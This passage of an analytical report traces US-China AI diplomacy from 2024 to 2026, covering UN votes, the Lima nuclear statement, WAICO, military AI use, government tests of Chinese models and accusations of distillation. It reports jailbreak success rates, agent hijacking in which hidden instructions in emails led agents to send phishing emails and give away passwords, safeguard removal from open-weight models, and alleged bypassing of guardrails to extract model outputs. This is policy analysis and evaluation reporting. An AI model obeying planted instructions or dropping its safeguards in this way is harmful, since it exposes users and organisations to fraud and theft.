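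Each government could support the other's resolution because neither text assigned blame. China maintains that its policing is lawful, so it could endorse a clause about human rights without admitting wrongdoing. The United States maintains that its controls are a narrow security measure, so it could likewise endorse a clause about discrimination. Both resolutions also left out military AI, where compromise would have been hardest. Each government wanted the votes of developing countries, which it was unlikely to win by opposing a resolution about their access to AI.

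General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The United States did not loosen its chip controls because of the July resolution, and China did not change how its police use AI because of the March one. Still, diplomats from the two countries agreed on common wording about AI while accusing each other elsewhere, including in the weeks before and after the Geneva talks.

### The nuclear statement in Lima

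Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on November 16, 2024, in Lima. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The United States Institute of Peace notes that China had never made such a statement before.

The presidents reached the AI agreement at a meeting where they also accused each other of wrongdoing. Xi told Biden that "small yard, high fences" was not how a major country should behave and that governments should not overstretch the concept of national security, according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He named four "red lines" for Washington, including human rights and China's right to development. Biden complained about Chinese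 cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and said he would prevent American technology from being used against the United States. A second Chinese account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), lists the AI agreement and "US suppression" of Chinese technology a few paragraphs apart.

The statement was possible largely because it required little of either government. Neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the promise did not affect access to chips. The United States, Britain and France had committed to human control in 2022, and the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to do the same since before the Geneva talks. Both presidents also had reasons to want a result. Biden had two months left in office, and Xi wanted a smooth change of government in Washington.

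The agreement still required China to change its position. China had declined to endorse a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul that September, and Sullivan pointed out that the two presidents had not reached this agreement at Woodside a year earlier. When reporters asked what had changed, he said, "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with the change. The talks may have helped, since the delegations discussed the danger of a computer starting a nuclear war, but nobody has published enough about the negotiations to confirm it. China may also have preferred making a statement directly with the United States to signing a text that US allies had shaped.

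The agreement is very thin. The presidents signed no joint document, and each government published the sentence in its own account. The agreement does not define "human control" or provide any way to check it. It covers the decision to use a weapon but not the systems that inform that decision. Suppose software wrongly detects incoming missiles and recommends an immediate launch, and a president has ten minutes to decide and no other information. The president formally makes the decision, but bases it mostly on the software's output. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to negotiate more detailed limits, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

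Sullivan made modest claims for the presidents' agreement. He said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought they should begin with a simple principle. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would keep to the agreement.

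In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* was still proposing that the two governments start an official dialogue on military AI to build on what Biden and Xi had said in Lima.

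## 2025 to mid-2026: Washington rejects global governance and Beijing accuses it of unilateralism

By then the new Trump administration had made clear that AI safety was not its priority. On February 11, 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vice President J.D. Vance spoke in Paris at the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he told the audience he was not there to talk about AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving commentary, quotes his caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

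Vance mainly criticised European regulation, as Associated Press (2025) noted, but he also repeated Washington's accusation against China without naming it. He said that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance, and that the administration would block them (transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also warned other governments against buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes.

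The Biden administration had claimed to be a responsible AI power on the grounds that it was making AI safer and keeping it away from governments that would use it for repression. Vance kept the second claim and played down the first, which gave Beijing an opening to present itself as more careful than Washington.

Sixty-two states, the African Union and the European Union signed the summit's closing statement. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

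The list of signatories is a poor guide to who took safety seriously. The statement called for AI that is open, safe and trustworthy, but also for wider access, good jobs and less environmental damage, and it contained no ambitious commitment on safety. For that reason, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, urged governments not to sign. The organisers had also left the international report on AI safety led by the researcher Yoshua Bengio out of the official programme. Washington refused to sign for a different reason, its dislike of regulation, but China gave up nothing by signing.

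### Two action plans in one week

On July 23, 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. In a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration complained that the United Nations, the G7 group of rich democracies and other bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for face recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and resist authoritarian influence. It also wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they would not buy from rivals.

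China released its own plan three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan calls AI an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Bruun and colleagues describe it as an expansion of Xi's 2023 initiative that relies heavily on cooperation between states, technology sharing and help for poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation the same day (Cao, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The two governments probably released their plans so close together by coincidence, since Trump had ordered his in January with a 180-day deadline and Shanghai holds its conference every July.

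Both plans addressed AI safety, although journalists could easily present them as a choice between an America that wanted to win and a China that wanted to share. The American plan instructed agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, fund research on how models work and can be controlled, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Washington was therefore doing more about safety than Vance's speech implied. The Chinese plan included testing, emergency responses and the exchange of information about threats, but these were proposals to the whole world and no particular official was responsible for them, so Beijing had committed itself to less than the plan suggested.

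### The votes at the United Nations

On August 26, 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on the technology's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, companies and others. The resolution passed by consensus. The United States chose not to demand a vote on it, although that same day it demanded one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

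A month later Washington took a much harder line. On September 24 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that such control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day.

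On February 12, 2026, the General Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

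The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She spoke of sovereignty and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China's own representative asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue".

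Lovelace's objection does not fit the panel very well. The panel can summarise research, but it cannot regulate anything, and its reports are not allowed to tell governments what to do. A more careful critic could argue that a body which defines the risks will influence the rules others write later, and that governments may use their nominees to steer it. Ukraine abstained over a similar concern, because it believed that the expert nominated by Russia had close ties to Russian state institutions. Britain was also concerned about independence, but it supported the panel and asked its members to publish their working methods.

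The General Assembly also voted on military AI in December 2025, and there the records of the two countries are less far apart.

| Date | What the resolution did | Result (for, against, abstaining) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | Let it pass | Let it pass |
| December 1, 2025 | Urged progress towards negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained |
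| December 1, 2025 | Arranged three days of talks on other military AI | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Did not oppose it or abstain |
| February 12, 2026 | Appointed the panel's 40 experts | 117, 2, 2 | Against | For |

The United States had voted for a similar resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration is one likely reason for the reversal.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

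Beijing turned Li's proposal into a treaty within a year. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The African and Asian founders include Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa.

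No Western country signed, and India's World reported that nobody expected one to. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The members are not simply a Chinese bloc. They include Iran and Sudan, but also Vietnam, which has a long territorial dispute with China, and Georgia, which joined the European Union's February statement welcoming the UN panel.

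WAICO deals only with civilian AI, according to an article-by-article reading of the agreement by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece (Magliveras, 2026). It is supposed to train people, encourage open-source development, match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. It also aims to address AI's risks.

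A council of all the members makes decisions by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Two-thirds of the members must be present. If all 37 signatories join, 25 would have to attend, and 17 of those 25 could carry a decision. China would have one vote like every other member, though it is the host and probably the main supplier of what the others want. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, so a Chinese AI company could help fund the organisation that recommends standards for its products.

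The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The low threshold allows WAICO to start quickly, but Magliveras warns that it could start very small and stay that way if the other signatories lose interest. In August 2026 Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, wrote in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how the organisation would work or be funded. She thought it was mostly a "container" for things China was already doing with individual countries.

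#### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the Shanghai conference the day after the signing, two months after he and Trump had agreed to start an AI dialogue. He named the United States only to credit the New Hampshire workshop where researchers first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years earlier. But the rest of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), contains most of Beijing's accusations in polite form. He said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and the world should avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI". He called China a "responsible major country" and listed the international proposals it had made since 2023 as evidence.

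Xi linked AI safety closely to Beijing's complaint about chips. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and in the same passage asked countries to oppose overstretching national security and putting one country's security above that of others. The pairing is more natural in Chinese, where *anquan* covers both safety and security, but it also means that Xi is asking governments that endorse his position on runaway AI to endorse his position on American export controls.

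Xi also made promises that others can check. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, open AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These offers are useful, and Vance made no comparable ones in Paris, but they are fairly small. Divided among some 130 developing countries, the 5,000 places come to about eight a year for each.

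### How far the accusation of unilateralism holds

At the UN, Beijing's accusation of unilateralism is accurate. The United States opposed a panel that all its major allies accepted, and Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in principle. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, many of them part of the UN.

"Unilateralism" goes too far as a description of American AI diplomacy in general. The United States joined the G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025. On September 23, 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for checking compliance with the treaty against biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. In February 2026, days after the vote on the scientific panel, the United States and China both endorsed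 the declaration of the next AI summit, in New Delhi. Washington was willing to cooperate on AI when it had chosen the subject or the partners, or when the text was voluntary. Beijing would answer that a group whose members Washington chooses is an exclusive one.

Refusing to join an initiative is also different from imposing rules on others. No treaty obliges the United States to support a scientific panel, and its vote did not stop the panel from starting work. The export controls on foreign-made chips are a better example of unilateral action, because they bind companies in other countries.

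Beijing's own record falls short of its speeches. WAICO is itself outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. Magliveras describes it as formally multilateral but "devised and so far executed by one state". Beijing can reply that membership is open to every country and the agreement calls for coordination with the UN. António Guterres also attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But his further remark that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" is almost as awkward for Beijing as for Washington.

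The bigger weakness of these proposals is that they would require little of China. The 2025 action plan is not binding. As a member of WAICO, China would have to pay its contributions and take part in the council. From what Magliveras describes, nothing in the agreement would require China to submit a model to outside testing, limit how its police use cameras, or publish anything about military AI. The council might later adopt binding rules, but most of its members join for technology and training, and they have little reason to press China, their supplier, about its conduct at home.

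In 2025 the EU issued a voluntary code of practice under which developers of the most capable AI models assess dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. By January 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed it, while Meta had refused and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company had endorsed it, according to Bruun and colleagues. Leading American laboratories had therefore accepted more outside scrutiny than leading Chinese ones, even though Washington rejects global governance and Beijing champions it. The comparison is rough, because these were decisions by companies rather than governments, and American companies have more business in Europe to protect.

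#### The American reply about authoritarian standards

Washington replies that international bodies would help spread the way authoritarian governments use AI. There is some evidence for this. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were proposing standards for face recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. One of them was the camera maker Dahua, which Commerce had just put on the Entity List. Poorer countries often adopt the agency's standards because they lack the staff to write their own.

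Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes a similar argument about WAICO in the comments that CEIAS collected. He says Beijing uses "true multilateralism" to mean that each state should control its own networks without interference from human rights law. An organisation that trains officials and coordinates standards can make this view seem normal, and its members can then promote it in more influential bodies. Blablová thinks influence is more likely to come through technology than through documents, because she expects countries that adopt cheap Chinese models and infrastructure to adopt some Chinese standards too. If she is right, a UN vote will do little to stop this, and good, inexpensive American products might do more.

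These are predictions, since WAICO has hardly begun to act. The reply also applies much less to the scientific panel than to WAICO. The EU, Britain, Canada and Australia all supported the panel, and they do not usually help Beijing export surveillance.

Even if the danger is real, Washington's response to it was odd. The American action plan had told diplomats to fight Chinese influence from inside international bodies. Two months later, China attended the opening of the Global Dialogue but American diplomats did not. Trump also ordered the government to leave 66 organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of mostly democratic governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Washington gains little by leaving the coalition, because its members argue against the authoritarian standards that Washington fears.

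### Beijing's accusation about military AI

Beijing's first complaint in March 2026 concerned cyberattacks, a subject on which it had usually been the accused. A reporter asked about news that the Pentagon was talking to American companies about AI tools that would automatically search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses to exploit in a war. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the United States the "leading source of instability in cyberspace", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). The reporter had quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who described the plan as "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

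On March 11 Jiang Bin of the defence ministry made the broader accusation. China Daily (2026) reported that he was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and said that AI should not "excessively affect war decisions". TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that he also opposed using a lead in the technology to seek "absolute military dominance", and warned that the world of the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

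The operations were a January raid on Caracas, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an air campaign against Iran that the United States and Israel began at the end of February. American newspapers reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in both. In Iran, Claude reportedly helped to suggest and rank targets as part of a system descended from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google employees protested against in 2018. The Pentagon was also bringing in a supplier to replace Anthropic. It confirmed that it had cleared Musk's Grok for classified work, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI*.

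During its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon had already said that it wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, confirmed in March that they were using AI in the war with Iran. He said that AI did in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when. A Pentagon directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

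Jiang combined several claims that the evidence supports to different degrees. The reports show that software helps officers choose targets, but not that algorithms choose whom to kill. His milder claim, that AI affects war decisions too much, is harder to dismiss. If a system produces hundreds of possible targets and an officer has a minute for each, the officer's approval may be little more than a formality, and the Pentagon has not published enough for outsiders to tell how much checking took place. The complaint about sovereignty has little to do with AI, since a raid to seize a foreign president would raise the same objection if it had been planned without AI.

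China is in a poor position to make the accusation because it has avoided many of the commitments that would make its criticism credible. Both countries endorsed a call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, but China did not join a separate declaration that the United States led that year. In 2024, the United States accepted a more detailed text in Seoul that China declined. Both countries declined its successor in Spain in February 2026, five weeks before Jiang spoke.

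The United States and China are closer on autonomous weapons than either admits. In the long-running Geneva negotiations, both countries, along with Israel and Russia, insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most other countries wanted to remove it because they feared a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. When 42 countries declared that they were ready to negotiate a new agreement, China and the United States did not join them.

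Beijing also intends to use AI in its own armed forces. According to Yuan (2026), the PLA has set 2035 as a milestone for its modernisation and regards "intelligentisation", its term for building AI into the way it fights, as one of the main elements. Its procurement notices show that it buys AI from hundreds of suppliers. Jiang could criticise the American military in such detail partly because an American company had publicly refused the military's demands and American newspapers had reported the dispute. People outside China know of no Chinese laboratory that has refused the PLA in the same way, though one may have done so.

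## 2025 to 2026: accusations over copied models, unsafe models and AI accidents

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model. Its chatbot quickly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Until then, Washington had mostly accused the Chinese state and the companies that supplied its police and army. With ordinary Americans now using a Chinese AI product, officials wanted to know how DeepSeek had built it, what it would refuse to do and whose political views it had learned. Beijing also began to complain more about American AI companies.

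### The House report on DeepSeek

The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published a bipartisan report on DeepSeek on April 16, 2025. The committee claimed that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, covertly altered answers to suit the CCP, had very probably copied American models, and appeared to run on advanced American chips.

The committee made stronger claims when it announced the report than in the report itself. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) stated that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85 percent of its responses. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the figure in the report referred only to politically sensitive topics. The announcement also presented the copying as fact, while the report called it "highly likely."

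The claim about data was the easiest to confirm, because DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary without the users' consent. These problems apply to DeepSeek's app and website, but an American company that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers does not have to send any data to China.

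The committee relied on DeepSeek's competitors for much of its evidence of copying. CyberScoop reports that an OpenAI executive wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's guardrails to extract its models' reasoning. Others in the industry said that DeepSeek staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts. OpenAI had an interest in making the accusation, but it was also well placed to detect such activity.

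### American tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested several Chinese models, as Trump's AI Action Plan instructed. The tests cover what the models can do and, in most cases, how well they resist misuse or how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

| Chinese model | American models compared | Ability | Safeguards or censorship |
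|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 56% on a software test, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Opus 4 | Agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
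| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier | No results in the published summary |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21% on a hacking test, against 57% for Mythos Preview | Resisted public hijacking attacks, but never refused to help develop an exploit |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Leading American models, unnamed | 32% on the same hacking test, against an average of 76% | Attempted hacking tasks when asked |

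CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

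CAISI measured censorship by asking each model politically sensitive questions and checking the answers against a list of Party talking points. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was about as censored as DeepSeek's model in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. This pattern fits a company obeying Chinese law at home better than one trying to spread propaganda abroad. A censorship score is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it specifies the language of the questions.

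CAISI estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged using a method from school examinations. The method uses test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving an easier one. CAISI then converted the abilities into scores. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

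DeepSeek's own tests had put the lag at about two months. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public, so V4 Pro is very unlikely to have trained on their answers. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate, though outsiders cannot check the private questions for mistakes or bias.

#### What a rival government's tests can show

CAISI has an interest in these results because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls and promotes American AI exports. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A government with that agenda could bias a test without falsifying anything, for example by choosing what to measure. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models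 count how often the models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but not how often they repeat the American government's.

The results nevertheless deserve a good deal of trust, partly because some were unwelcome in Washington. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost, but seven months later it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model, and that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests even after a jailbreak. The models are also open-weight, so a Chinese laboratory can repeat most of the public tests and object if the numbers are wrong.

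A British government institute, UK AISI, also took part in the test of Kimi K3. Its joint report with its American counterpart, CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a simulated attack on a company's network that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 also did not take full control of the targeted software in any of 41 exploit tasks, while leading American models did so in about 20. Because Britain is a close American ally, its participation is only a partial check, but it makes a purely political result less likely.

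Comparing safeguards is harder. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, with the developers' extra filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek may add to their own services. CAISI acknowledged that tests of those services might give different results. The comparison could make GLM-5.2 look less safe than it is on Z.ai's website, but it could also understate the risk from criminals who download the model, since they can remove its refusals too.

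Private researchers also found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, but some well-known American models of the time had them too. In January 2025 the American technology company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, which blocked none of them. The same method succeeded 96 percent of the time on a large Llama model from Meta and 86 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26 percent on OpenAI's o1-preview.

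The GLM-5.2 results were mixed, but supporters of tougher policy have tended to simplify them. One wrote in Just Security that Chinese models' safeguards are "consistently weak" and urged Washington to "degrade China's AI developers". A government that wanted to encourage better safeguards in China would have reason to acknowledge the mixed results.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published its own assessment of American and Chinese models. It judged them by the same criteria and reported that none had crossed its "red lines" for severe danger. However, Chinese laboratories can test closed American models only in the versions available to customers. American companies gave CAISI versions with some safeguards switched off, which reveal much more about what a model can do, but the companies are unlikely to give Beijing the same access.

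### The House chairmen's report of November 2026

By late 2026, American officials worried less about Chinese models being inferior than about their being good enough to become indispensable. The Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the subject on November 20, after a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the spread of open-weight Chinese models to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to help remove from American telephone networks.

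The chairmen examined three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), models that Airbnb adapted from Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated it might need six months to replace one of them. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would omit nearly all of this use.

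The chairmen's warning that dependence on Chinese models might become a problem is partly a forecast. They pointed out that some newer Chinese licences require large businesses to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that has already downloaded a model can generally keep using it, unlike a phone network that needs spare parts from Huawei, but the company could fall behind if its supplier stopped releasing new versions. The chairmen also conceded that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

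The chairmen's evidence about hacking is more alarming. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months before. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the government's standards institute separately identified the model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. The chairmen wrote that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had done far worse than the leading American models, so even an accurate government test of a model's abilities can mislead people a few months later.

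This danger comes from combining the ability with open weights, so an American model with both would pose it too. The chairmen want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but users could still remove the models' safeguards. This problem also weakens Beijing's case for sharing powerful models.

### The distillation accusation

Companies published the first detailed figures on copying. In February 2026 Google described an attempt to copy Gemini with 100,000 queries, and Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that Washington most often accuses. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories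 from technical records of the requests and, in some cases, from information shared by other companies.

Sixteen million exchanges is far less text than developers use to train a large model from scratch, but it is plenty for the later stage of teaching the model to reason or write code. DeepSeek showed this in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples generated by R1 and its base model to make much smaller models better at reasoning. The volume Anthropic reported could therefore have been very useful to its competitors.

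The White House took up the accusation in the Kratsios memorandum of April 23, three weeks before Trump was due in Beijing. Kratsios promised to share information about copying campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalty, and commentators in *Lawfare* doubted that it would worry Chinese laboratories much. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

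#### The advisory of September 8

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave far more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They made separate allegations against each of the six companies they named.

| Company | Alleged period | American models allegedly copied | Alleged purpose |
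|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning and specialised skills for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Coding, mathematics and other skills for the Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
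| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Building its own models |

The agencies wrote that the companies had disguised their requests and spread them over many accounts and intermediaries. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the detail about each company "unusually specific". But the agencies' section on who was responsible gives only conclusions and lists of models, with no account records, traffic data or samples that an outsider could check. The agencies may have withheld these to protect their sources or companies' methods of detecting copying. They also gave no basis for the phrase "Likely with Chinese government awareness". "Awareness" could mean anything from an official reading about the practice in a newspaper to an official approving it in advance.

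Some of the published details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, and all three American models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use and modify.

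The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 could be true, but Moonshot would have had little time to do it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Five weeks might be enough to refine a nearly finished model, but not to build one.

Despite these problems, and even without the raw data, there is fairly strong evidence for the central accusation that Chinese developers queried American models on a large scale, against the owners' rules. Several American companies reported similar activity from their own records, and the agencies have other ways of learning what Chinese companies do. The evidence is much weaker for the agencies' further claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work, because establishing that would require knowing how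 good the models would have been without it.

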